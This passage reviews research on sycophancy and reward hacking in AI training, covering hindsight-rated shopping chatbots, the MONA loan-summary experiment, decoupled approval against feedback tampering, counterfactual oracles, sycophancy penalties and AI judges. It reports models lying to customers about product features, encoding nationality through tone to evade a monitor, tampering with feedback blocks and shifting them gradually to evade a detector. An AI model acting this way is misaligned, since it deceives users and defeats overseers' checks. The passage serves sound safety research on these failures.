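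The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two suitable TVs cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

The chatbots were small Llama models. A larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and usually served as the world model too. The customers visited two stores and chose the one with the better service. In ordinary training, they chose immediately after the conversations. In training with hindsight, they chose after making a purchase and learning whether it met their requirement. The table gives the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

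| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight, large world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

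During training on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell to an average of −0.71. That average means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied when they left the store. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 TV had 8K resolution, although the TV's description didn't give its resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 TV, which was the cheapest one with 8K resolution.

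Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, using Llama 3. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback substantially improved utility.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

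| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings couldn't have told the two chatbots apart, although one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because real people gave the ratings. But they shopped for about five minutes with none of their own money at stake, and the researchers assigned their requirements.

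The training relied on simulated customers. To check them, the researchers asked 30 people to choose between the two stores in each of ten scenarios. In all ten, the majority agreed with the simulated customer, which is reassuring, though ten is a small number of scenarios.

Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. One benchmark measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, and lower scores are better. The original Llama 3 scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback in the store raised the score to 0.700, while training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667. These changes are small, and helping customers shop for a TV gives a chatbot little practice in disagreeing with people's opinions.

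### How outcomes brought reward hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval on made-up loan applications. In the first step, a language model summarizes an application, and a monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the second, the model sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70 percent of the time.

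A correct decision earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 because the model had learned to describe the same finances favorably for one nationality and doubtfully for the other, and then to base its decision on the tone. MONA, which gives the summary no credit for the later decision, prevented this.

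The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. They had a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, decide on the loan using each summary, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The hacking returned, because although the frozen copy couldn't learn a code, it already tended to reject applicants whose summaries sounded doubtful. The model in training could therefore influence the copy's decisions through tone.

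The theorem about control incentives explains why. Once approval depends on later events, those events affect the agent's score, even if the training code still has a horizon of one step. A hindsight rating of a chat response has the same effect because anything that happens before the rating can influence it, even though it is a single reward for a single turn.

The loan experiment is weaker evidence against hindsight ratings than it first appears, because its outcome score was designed to be wrong: it rewarded decisions based on nationality. In the store, a good outcome was good for the customer, so a chatbot that steered people toward good outcomes was helping them. The two results are consistent if rewarding outcomes is safe only when the system can't make a bad outcome look good.

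Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies their list to a restaurateur who approves or disapproves of a system's advice about the café.

| What the restaurateur does | When advice earns approval |
|---|---|
| Imagines carrying out the rest of the plan personally | It helps with the restaurateur's own plan |
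| Predicts how useful the advice will be | The restaurateur can see why it would help |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | The forecasters expect a high score, perhaps for a bad reason |
| Follows the advice in a simulator | It leads the restaurateur to a high-scoring result |
| Lets the system run the café in a simulator | The system's own plan scores well there |
| Lets the system run the real café | The system's own plan scores well, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

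The team expects the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Hindsight simulation is closest to the fourth, because a simulated person reads the advice and acts on it. Farquhar and colleagues see a weakness in the fourth method: the system can nudge the person into unknowingly completing a hack, as happened with the frozen copy.

The MONA team also replies to Liang and colleagues. They accept that hindsight feedback is aimed at sycophancy, which MONA doesn't solve. But they argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to keep feedback based on foresight and address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for evaluating responses. The two teams therefore disagree less about a shopping assistant than about an agent whose plans people can't follow. The main danger with the assistant is a false claim about a TV, while the agent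 might produce a flawed result that looks excellent to everyone who inspects it.

### YouTube's longer horizon

YouTube earlier tried to reduce clickbait by giving its recommender a longer horizon, so that later consequences counted. Carroll and colleagues describe the test as successful, citing a 2019 talk by Chen about the recommender.

They also warn that the same change can reward other kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. We can show how this might happen by adding a habit-forming feed to the earlier clickbait example, again with invented numbers. The feed earns only 3 on each of the first five turns, while the habit develops, and 9 on every turn after that.

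| Turns counted | Solid news | Clickbait | Habit-forming feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 60 |

Solid news is the best of the three for horizons of two to seven turns. A developer who lengthened the horizon from one turn to five would see clickbait disappear and might reasonably lengthen it again, but going past seven turns would make the result worse. The addiction case is hypothetical, and Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

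A hindsight rating has one advantage over a longer horizon here, which is that people can rate an earlier recommendation as bad while still clicking. A longer horizon adds up later clicks, and a person with a habit clicks a lot. Whether they would rate it that way depends on whether they recognize the habit and blame the recommendation for it.

### Harms that arrive late or never

A customer finds out within days that a TV lacks 8K resolution, but the café might take two years to fail. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model that gave the advice.

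*RLHS* includes a formal result about waiting. Suppose the rater sees N steps of consequences, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The comparison between two responses can then be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

Ordinary RLHF is the case where N is zero. Each further step multiplies the bound on the error by γ, so hindsight helps less when the person cares more about the distant future, which puts γ closer to 1. If a step is a month and γ is 0.9, waiting ten months reduces the bound to 35 percent of its original size. If γ is 0.99, the same wait reduces it only to 90 percent.

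Some harms never become visible. One customer in the store experiment needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, and the customer did not learn of the cheaper option afterward. On the study's scale, the purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1.

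This loss is small, but the same gap can hide larger losses. People in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would face no penalty in hindsight. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which raised doubts about trips it had failed to book, could avoid a bad rating in the same way. Someone who doesn't apologize to a friend because a chatbot assured them they didn't owe an apology won't find out how the friend would have responded.

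Liang and colleagues call their main method *partial hindsight* because the rater learns only some of what happened. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gives the rater all the hindsight information, and it brought satisfaction into line with utility. This is easy to provide in a simulated store, but in real life nobody can show the café owner how the other street would have worked out, so complete hindsight about choices not made has to come from a simulation.

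### Who supplies the outcomes?

Simulation removes the wait for real consequences and spares people real losses. It can also run the same case many times. A real café opens only once, so its owner may blame good advice for a bad result that was due to luck. A world model can produce a hundred possible futures for the café and average over them.

The rating is then only as reliable as the world model's predictions. In the store, simulating the outcome mostly means checking whether a product has a feature that the description already lists. This may be why the chatbot's own small model did nearly as well in that role as a model ten times its size. Predicting business on a street where two cafés have just closed is much harder.

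Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model are fairly harmless because they don't depend on the response, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. The chatbot does lack that incentive, but it can still benefit from an error it didn't cause. Suppose the world model is too optimistic and gives the café a 60 percent chance of success instead of 30. Opening then appears to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, more than the 0 for dropping the plan. Training would reward advice to open, and every simulated owner would approve in hindsight because most of their simulated cafés had succeeded.

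A world model that could accurately predict how the café will do would also be useful without hindsight. The restaurateur could read its forecast before rating the advice, much like the help from the research team or prediction market in the list above. Both methods would then depend on the same forecast, and in either case it would be harder for a convincing response to override it. But hindsight simulation also has to predict what the restaurateur does after reading the response. This gives credit to advice that people actually follow, but it also rewards a system for pushing them to follow it.

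### Can a changed person judge fairly?

The theory behind hindsight simulation assumes that each person has fixed preferences and makes mistakes only in predicting the future. Seeing the outcome corrects those mistakes, but it doesn't help if the response has changed what the person wants.

When a response can change the rater, a hindsight rating works like the final reward that Carroll and colleagues describe, because the person judges the response by the preferences they have at the end. This is attractive because people often understand their own interests better with experience, but it ignores what they wanted at the start.

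Their examples show that whether a later rating helps depends on the kind of influence. A disillusioned reader rates clickbait badly, so the best policy under final reward is to show solid news on every turn, including the last. But Bob still rates conspiracy theories at 100 after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and waiting longer doesn't help if he stays one. Rating in hindsight protects people from influence they come to regret, but it gives a system full credit for influence they come to endorse, whether or not they would have agreed to it beforehand.

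The timing of the rating can also matter. Another of the study's characters, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but dislikes the life whenever he tries it. Under final reward, the best policy encourages him to write on every turn except the last, then leaves him alone. He stops writing, his old ambition returns, and he looks back approvingly on a period he hated at the time.

Only evidence can show how common such cases are. In the human study, ratings of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once people learned the truth, so after five minutes with it they evidently still wanted a product that met the requirement. It is easy to check a label for 8K resolution, but someone who has spent months taking personal problems to an agreeable chatbot may be less sure what to compare its advice with.

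### Testing the two approaches together

Farquhar and colleagues left for later work the question of how much approval can depend on outcomes before hacking returns. Heath took up that question in 2026 with the small Camera Dropbox study described earlier. Heath also tested noisy and deliberately wrong approval, and horizons of one and four moves. The agents mostly failed at the task, so the study doesn't settle the question. It also didn't include ratings given in hindsight.

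The simulated store would be a good place to compare early and late ratings directly. The same customer could return for five purchases, and the chatbot could try to lower the customer's standards in the first conversation, for example by saying that nobody needs 8K resolution. This would make the customer easier to satisfy in every later purchase. If the customer rates the first conversation after one purchase, the rating can't reward the chatbot for the other four, but if the rating comes after all five, the customer may give that conversation some of the credit for a run of satisfactory products. Varying the delay would show how long raters can wait before their ratings start to reward the delayed influence that short horizons were meant to rule out.

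## Can the rating be protected while the objective stays per-turn?

Hindsight ratings reduce flattery by taking later events into account. Other proposals still use an immediate rating but change how it is produced. A response can raise that rating by changing the rater, exploiting a weakness the rater already has, or hiding something. Most of these proposals address only one of the three.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

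An answer can't influence people who never read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this fact to design what they call a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. They make the worst-case assumption that some possible answer would talk its readers into anything.

Suppose the café owner asks how much the café would take in its first year. Usually the system answers, its reward is zero, and its training episode ends before the owner reads a word. On a small random share of occasions there is an *erasure*. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the true figure and scores the answer against it. The reward is

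I · S(F, o),

where F is the true figure, o is the answer, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected figure. One example is −(F − o)². Persuasion needs a reader, and whenever there is a reader the reward is zero, so the system does best by giving its honest estimate.

The estimate is of what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Whenever investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and investors saw a forecast of 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody saw, but not for the ones investors saw.

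The design also needs a question that a machine can score later. The paper notes that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer has been erased. Likewise, the developer learns the café's takings only if the owner opens it without having seen the advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning. Real users then never lose an answer, but the design depends heavily on that model.

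A question like "Is this a good plan?" has no true figure that a developer could wait for and score answers against. The developer could have an annotator in a sealed room score the erased answers, but the annotator would still read them and could be persuaded by them. The room also wouldn't remove a liking for praise that the annotator already had.

### Scoring by the user's original opinions

A recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by changing its users. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give the example of posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user then doesn't increase its reward, because the predictions are still based on those original preferences.

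Scoring the system by a person's original opinions is the right remedy for Bob. He objected to the conspiracy theories at first, so the system would not push them on him. But this scoring also gives no credit for changes people would welcome. Diana objects to the nudge when she is tired, so her trainer would never give it.

The hard part is building a model of the original user. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if people saw it on its own, which excludes the effect of earlier posts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly fit such models to past clicks. When people start reacting differently to recommendations, the model then changes too, and the incentive to influence people may return.

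Ratings in chat are harder to protect than clicks on headlines, because people can click on a headline before they read the article but must read an answer before they rate it. Showing raters one answer at a time excludes the influence of earlier answers, but not that of the answer being rated. Training on such ratings mainly guards against influence that pays off in later turns, which a one-turn objective already doesn't reward. The café owner also liked praise before reading any of the answers.

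### Asking about a different response

*Decoupled approval* separates the action a system takes from the action the overseer judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's score.

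Suppose a user would normally rate criticism 6 and praise 5, but receiving praise puts them in a good mood that adds 2 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, praise scores 7 and beats criticism. Now suppose the system gives praise half the time, and the user then rates a separately drawn response. The good mood adds 1 point on average whether that response is criticism or praise, so criticism scores 7 and praise 6. The researchers prove that a bonus that is the same for every rated response does not change the average training update.

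The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can change that record by pushing the blocks. The approval signal came from a network trained earlier on the true reward, so it was accurate, and it did not account for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
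|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with a one-step horizon | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with a one-step horizon | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was probably accidental. In the second row, a one-step horizon partly solved the problem. Agents trained on approval alone didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks, but used them when they lay on the route to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining block use. The results average only two runs per method.

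The proof doesn't apply well to conversation because it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. Almost any persuasive chat response is one. An overseer can judge a short description of a robot's next move before the robot makes it, but they have to read an answer to judge it, and the false promise about spring trade influences whoever reads it.

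Decoupling also preserves the overseer's existing judgments, sound or not. If a user in a normal mood rates praise 8 and criticism 6, the method preserves that 2-point preference for praise.

### Subtracting the reward for agreement

If the bias was present from the start, a developer can try to measure it and remove it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The correction is a penalty, λ, on every response that agrees with a user's false belief.

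Their analysis of amplification supplies the size. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β · r) among the base model's agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response divides m₁ by exp(β · λ). The odds stay where they started if exp(β · λ) equals m₁/m₀, so

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller of the two. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have reached.

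In the example about muscle turning into fat, every agreeing response had a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then exp(0.5β), and the penalty is 0.5 at any strength of training. With β at 4, the penalty keeps agreement at 30 percent, whereas without it agreement would rise to 76 percent.

When rewards vary within each group, the penalty needed depends on β. In the earlier case where 1 percent of corrections were outstanding, it is 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 3 it is zero, because training already favors correction without a penalty. A developer who set the penalty early in training would need to keep adjusting it.

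Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. With a single penalty, agreement can still be well above the base rate on some prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a reward gap of 0.5 toward agreement and half have the same gap toward correction, again with a base rate of 30 percent and β at 4. A shared penalty of about 0.21 brings average agreement back to 30 percent, but the model still agrees with 58 percent of the false beliefs in the first half.

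The penalty does not address sycophancy in the base model, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. It also lowers the score of every agreeing response by the same amount, so the agreeing responses that still score highest are the ones raters find most convincing. Finally, it does not apply to confident errors that agree with nobody.

### Can a developer detect agreement reliably?

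Applying the penalty requires detecting during training that the user holds a false belief and that the response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small purpose-built classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that responses often agree by implication or selective framing, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

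Small gaps in detection matter a great deal under strong training. Suppose the detector for the muscle prompt misses a tenth of the agreeing responses, perhaps those that never quite say yes. These keep their full advantage of 0.5. With β at 4, total agreement rises from 30 to 41 percent. With β at 8, it reaches 73 percent, compared with 96 percent without any penalty. The detector therefore helps, but much of the agreement it prevents is replaced by agreement it misses.

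Something similar happened in the apple-collecting experiment, where the researchers trained a detector for tampering and penalized the agent whenever the detector fired. The agent learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes, slightly more than without a detector. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

People don't fully agree about what to detect either. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how well GPT-4o judged whether a response suggests the user did something wrong. It matched the majority of three human labelers 81.5 percent of the time, while the humans matched one another 75.2 percent of the time on average. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labeled 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic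 or indeterminate. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86 percent of the conversations, although two of the three had co-written the paper.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several responses. That supports the general approach, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder penalty would.

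### Labelers who did not write the prompt

A developer might prefer to collect less biased ratings in the first place. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that part of the bias comes from raters who share the user's mistake. Raters are most likely to share it when they wrote the prompt themselves, so hiring someone else to judge the answers should produce less sycophantic models.

Having strangers rate the answers makes the reward favor correction only if few enough of them share the user's misconception. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters who hold the misconception choose the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time and other raters choose it 40 percent of the time. If the users who wrote the prompts hold the misconception and do the rating, agreement wins 80 percent of comparisons. If strangers do the rating and one in ten shares the misconception, agreement wins 44 percent, so the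 reward favors correction. If seven in ten share it, agreement still wins 68 percent.

The conjecture is untested. Comparing Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers can't test it, because the two datasets differ in too many other ways. A proper test would have both strangers and the people who wrote the questions judge the same pairs of answers, then train a separate model on each group's judgments.

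Using independent labelers also loses information about the user's situation. A labeler doesn't know whether the café owner has savings to fall back on, and may prefer a generic warning to advice that fits the case.

### AI judges and written rubrics

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can give it written criteria (a *rubric*). But the rubric can introduce the same bias the developer wanted to avoid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

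They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on scores from a judge using each rubric and, for comparison, from a judge using a rubric that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases when the rubric emphasized the value, 36.9 percent when it favored the opposite, and 37.9 percent when the judge was neutral. For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was more common with the rubric that emphasized the value, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to almost 3 at the end.

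The researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The result is therefore a reason to write rubrics carefully, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy. The 3-point gap is also small, though it was still widening when training stopped.

Telling the judge that sycophancy is bad may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character into 329 criteria. Three open models ranked candidate responses using the document as a guide, and the researchers estimated how much weight each of the 89 most relevant criteria carried in the rankings. Sycophancy had a positive weight, even though the document discourages it.

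Because the reward was a plain weighted sum, the researchers could see that weight and change it. After they penalized sycophancy, the trained models' answers depended much less on the user's stated beliefs, including on topics left out of training. This is better evidence for correcting the reward than theory alone. The detector was unusual in comparing each response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. It could therefore check for a change in substance without first establishing who was right, but it required extra computation for every response it scored.

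An AI judge can also overrate a kind of response so rare that nobody notices. Suppose 1 percent of a model's responses are bad and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones. An expert who checks 100 typical responses will see about one bad one. By the same formula for the optimal policy, training with β at 4 raises the share of bad responses to 36 percent, and with β at 8 to 97 percent. If the bad responses take many forms, correcting the judge on one form won't reveal the others.

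Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, therefore choose different responses for experts to check. They start from a model already optimized against the flawed judge and give extra weight to its less common outputs, which a slightly different reward might favor. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on these responses reduced reward hacking, while using labels on typical responses did not. The method assumes that the initial judge is not too far from the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. It also inherits any bias that the experts share.

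### Answers that a machine can check

For some tasks, the developer doesn't need to rely on opinions. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confident it sounds. This closes all three routes if the check covers everything that matters. If it doesn't, the model can exploit the gap, as one did when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

Sycophancy seems to be rare in mathematics. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and comparable models on several sets of mathematical problems and found no meaningful sycophancy. It was more common where questions were ambiguous and models were less confident of the answer. But the models answered nearly all the mathematical problems correctly, and a model that is confident of its answer has little tendency to shift toward the user's, so the result doesn't show that checkable rewards are the reason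 sycophancy was rare.

In the café plan, by contrast, a machine can check the arithmetic in the cash-flow forecast, but not whether the owner would be happier keeping their old job. Training on checkable tasks may build habits of honesty that carry over to such questions, or the habits may not carry over, and the same raters would still judge the answers.

### Giving raters help

Where people have to judge, AI systems could help them, and Uesato and colleagues mention two proposals for this. In *amplification*, the overseer uses the AI system itself as an assistant while deciding on a score. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides and the person picks the winner, which may be easier than finding the flaws alone.

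Help of this kind is one of the few remedies aimed at hidden information. If the café answer leaves out the roadworks, a critic that has read the same documents can point them out before the owner rates it. This help may do less about a fondness for praise, because an owner who is told that an answer is flattering can still enjoy it.

In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers read both sides before choosing, as in a very short debate. The results are encouraging for claims a rater can follow, but much less so for harder claims, where raters most need help.

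A critic also needs training, and if it is rewarded for convincing the rater, it has the same one-turn incentive to mislead as the system it criticizes. Debate relies on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Experiments in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as they debunked them suggest that this advantage can be small when only one side is speaking. An opponent who can expose false claims might restore that advantage.

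### How large should a step be?

All of these methods work better when the thing to be judged is small. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to limit each step to the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely smaller than any single action that could do unacceptable harm. They give a turn of dialogue and a single web request as natural units.

Rating a chat response in smaller units would limit how much a rating can reward earlier text for influencing the judgment of later text. If a different person rated each paragraph of the café answer, the compliment in the first paragraph could no longer soften the judgment of a weak argument in the fifth, though the compliment itself would still score well.

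The advice is much harder to follow for an agent. Suppose the owner asks it to investigate the location, and it spends four hours searching records, reading accounts and building a spreadsheet before it returns a report. The owner sees one response, but technically every search result or program output that the agent could react to ends a step. At one step every 30 seconds, the investigation has 480 steps.

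If the developer treats the whole job as a single action with a single rating, the short horizon has no effect. The agent could avoid the council's list of roadworks in the first hour and write a reassuring summary in the fourth, and a happy owner's rating would reinforce both. Likewise, if the MONA coding experiment had counted the tests and the program as one action, the reward for the program would again have reinforced writing trivial tests.

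A person who spent one minute rating each of the 480 steps would need eight hours for a single attempt, and training may require many thousands of attempts. The developer would have to leave most of the rating to AI judges, which have the weaknesses just described. Small steps can also be hard to judge in isolation, because skipping one document usually looks like a sensible way to save time.

Uesato and colleagues noticed the same tension in robotics. People find it more natural to approve a goal, such as going to a certain place, than a command to one motor. But a single high-level action can set off a long series of smaller ones, and tampering may happen within that series.

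A compromise is to stop the agent at intervals and have someone assess the work so far. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the rewards for the next few steps and then adds an overseer's approval of the resulting state. This requires fewer judgments, but later rewards can then indirectly affect what the agent learns to do earlier, in ways the researchers find hard to predict. The right interval also depends on how much an agent can conceal between inspections, and more capable agents can probably conceal more.
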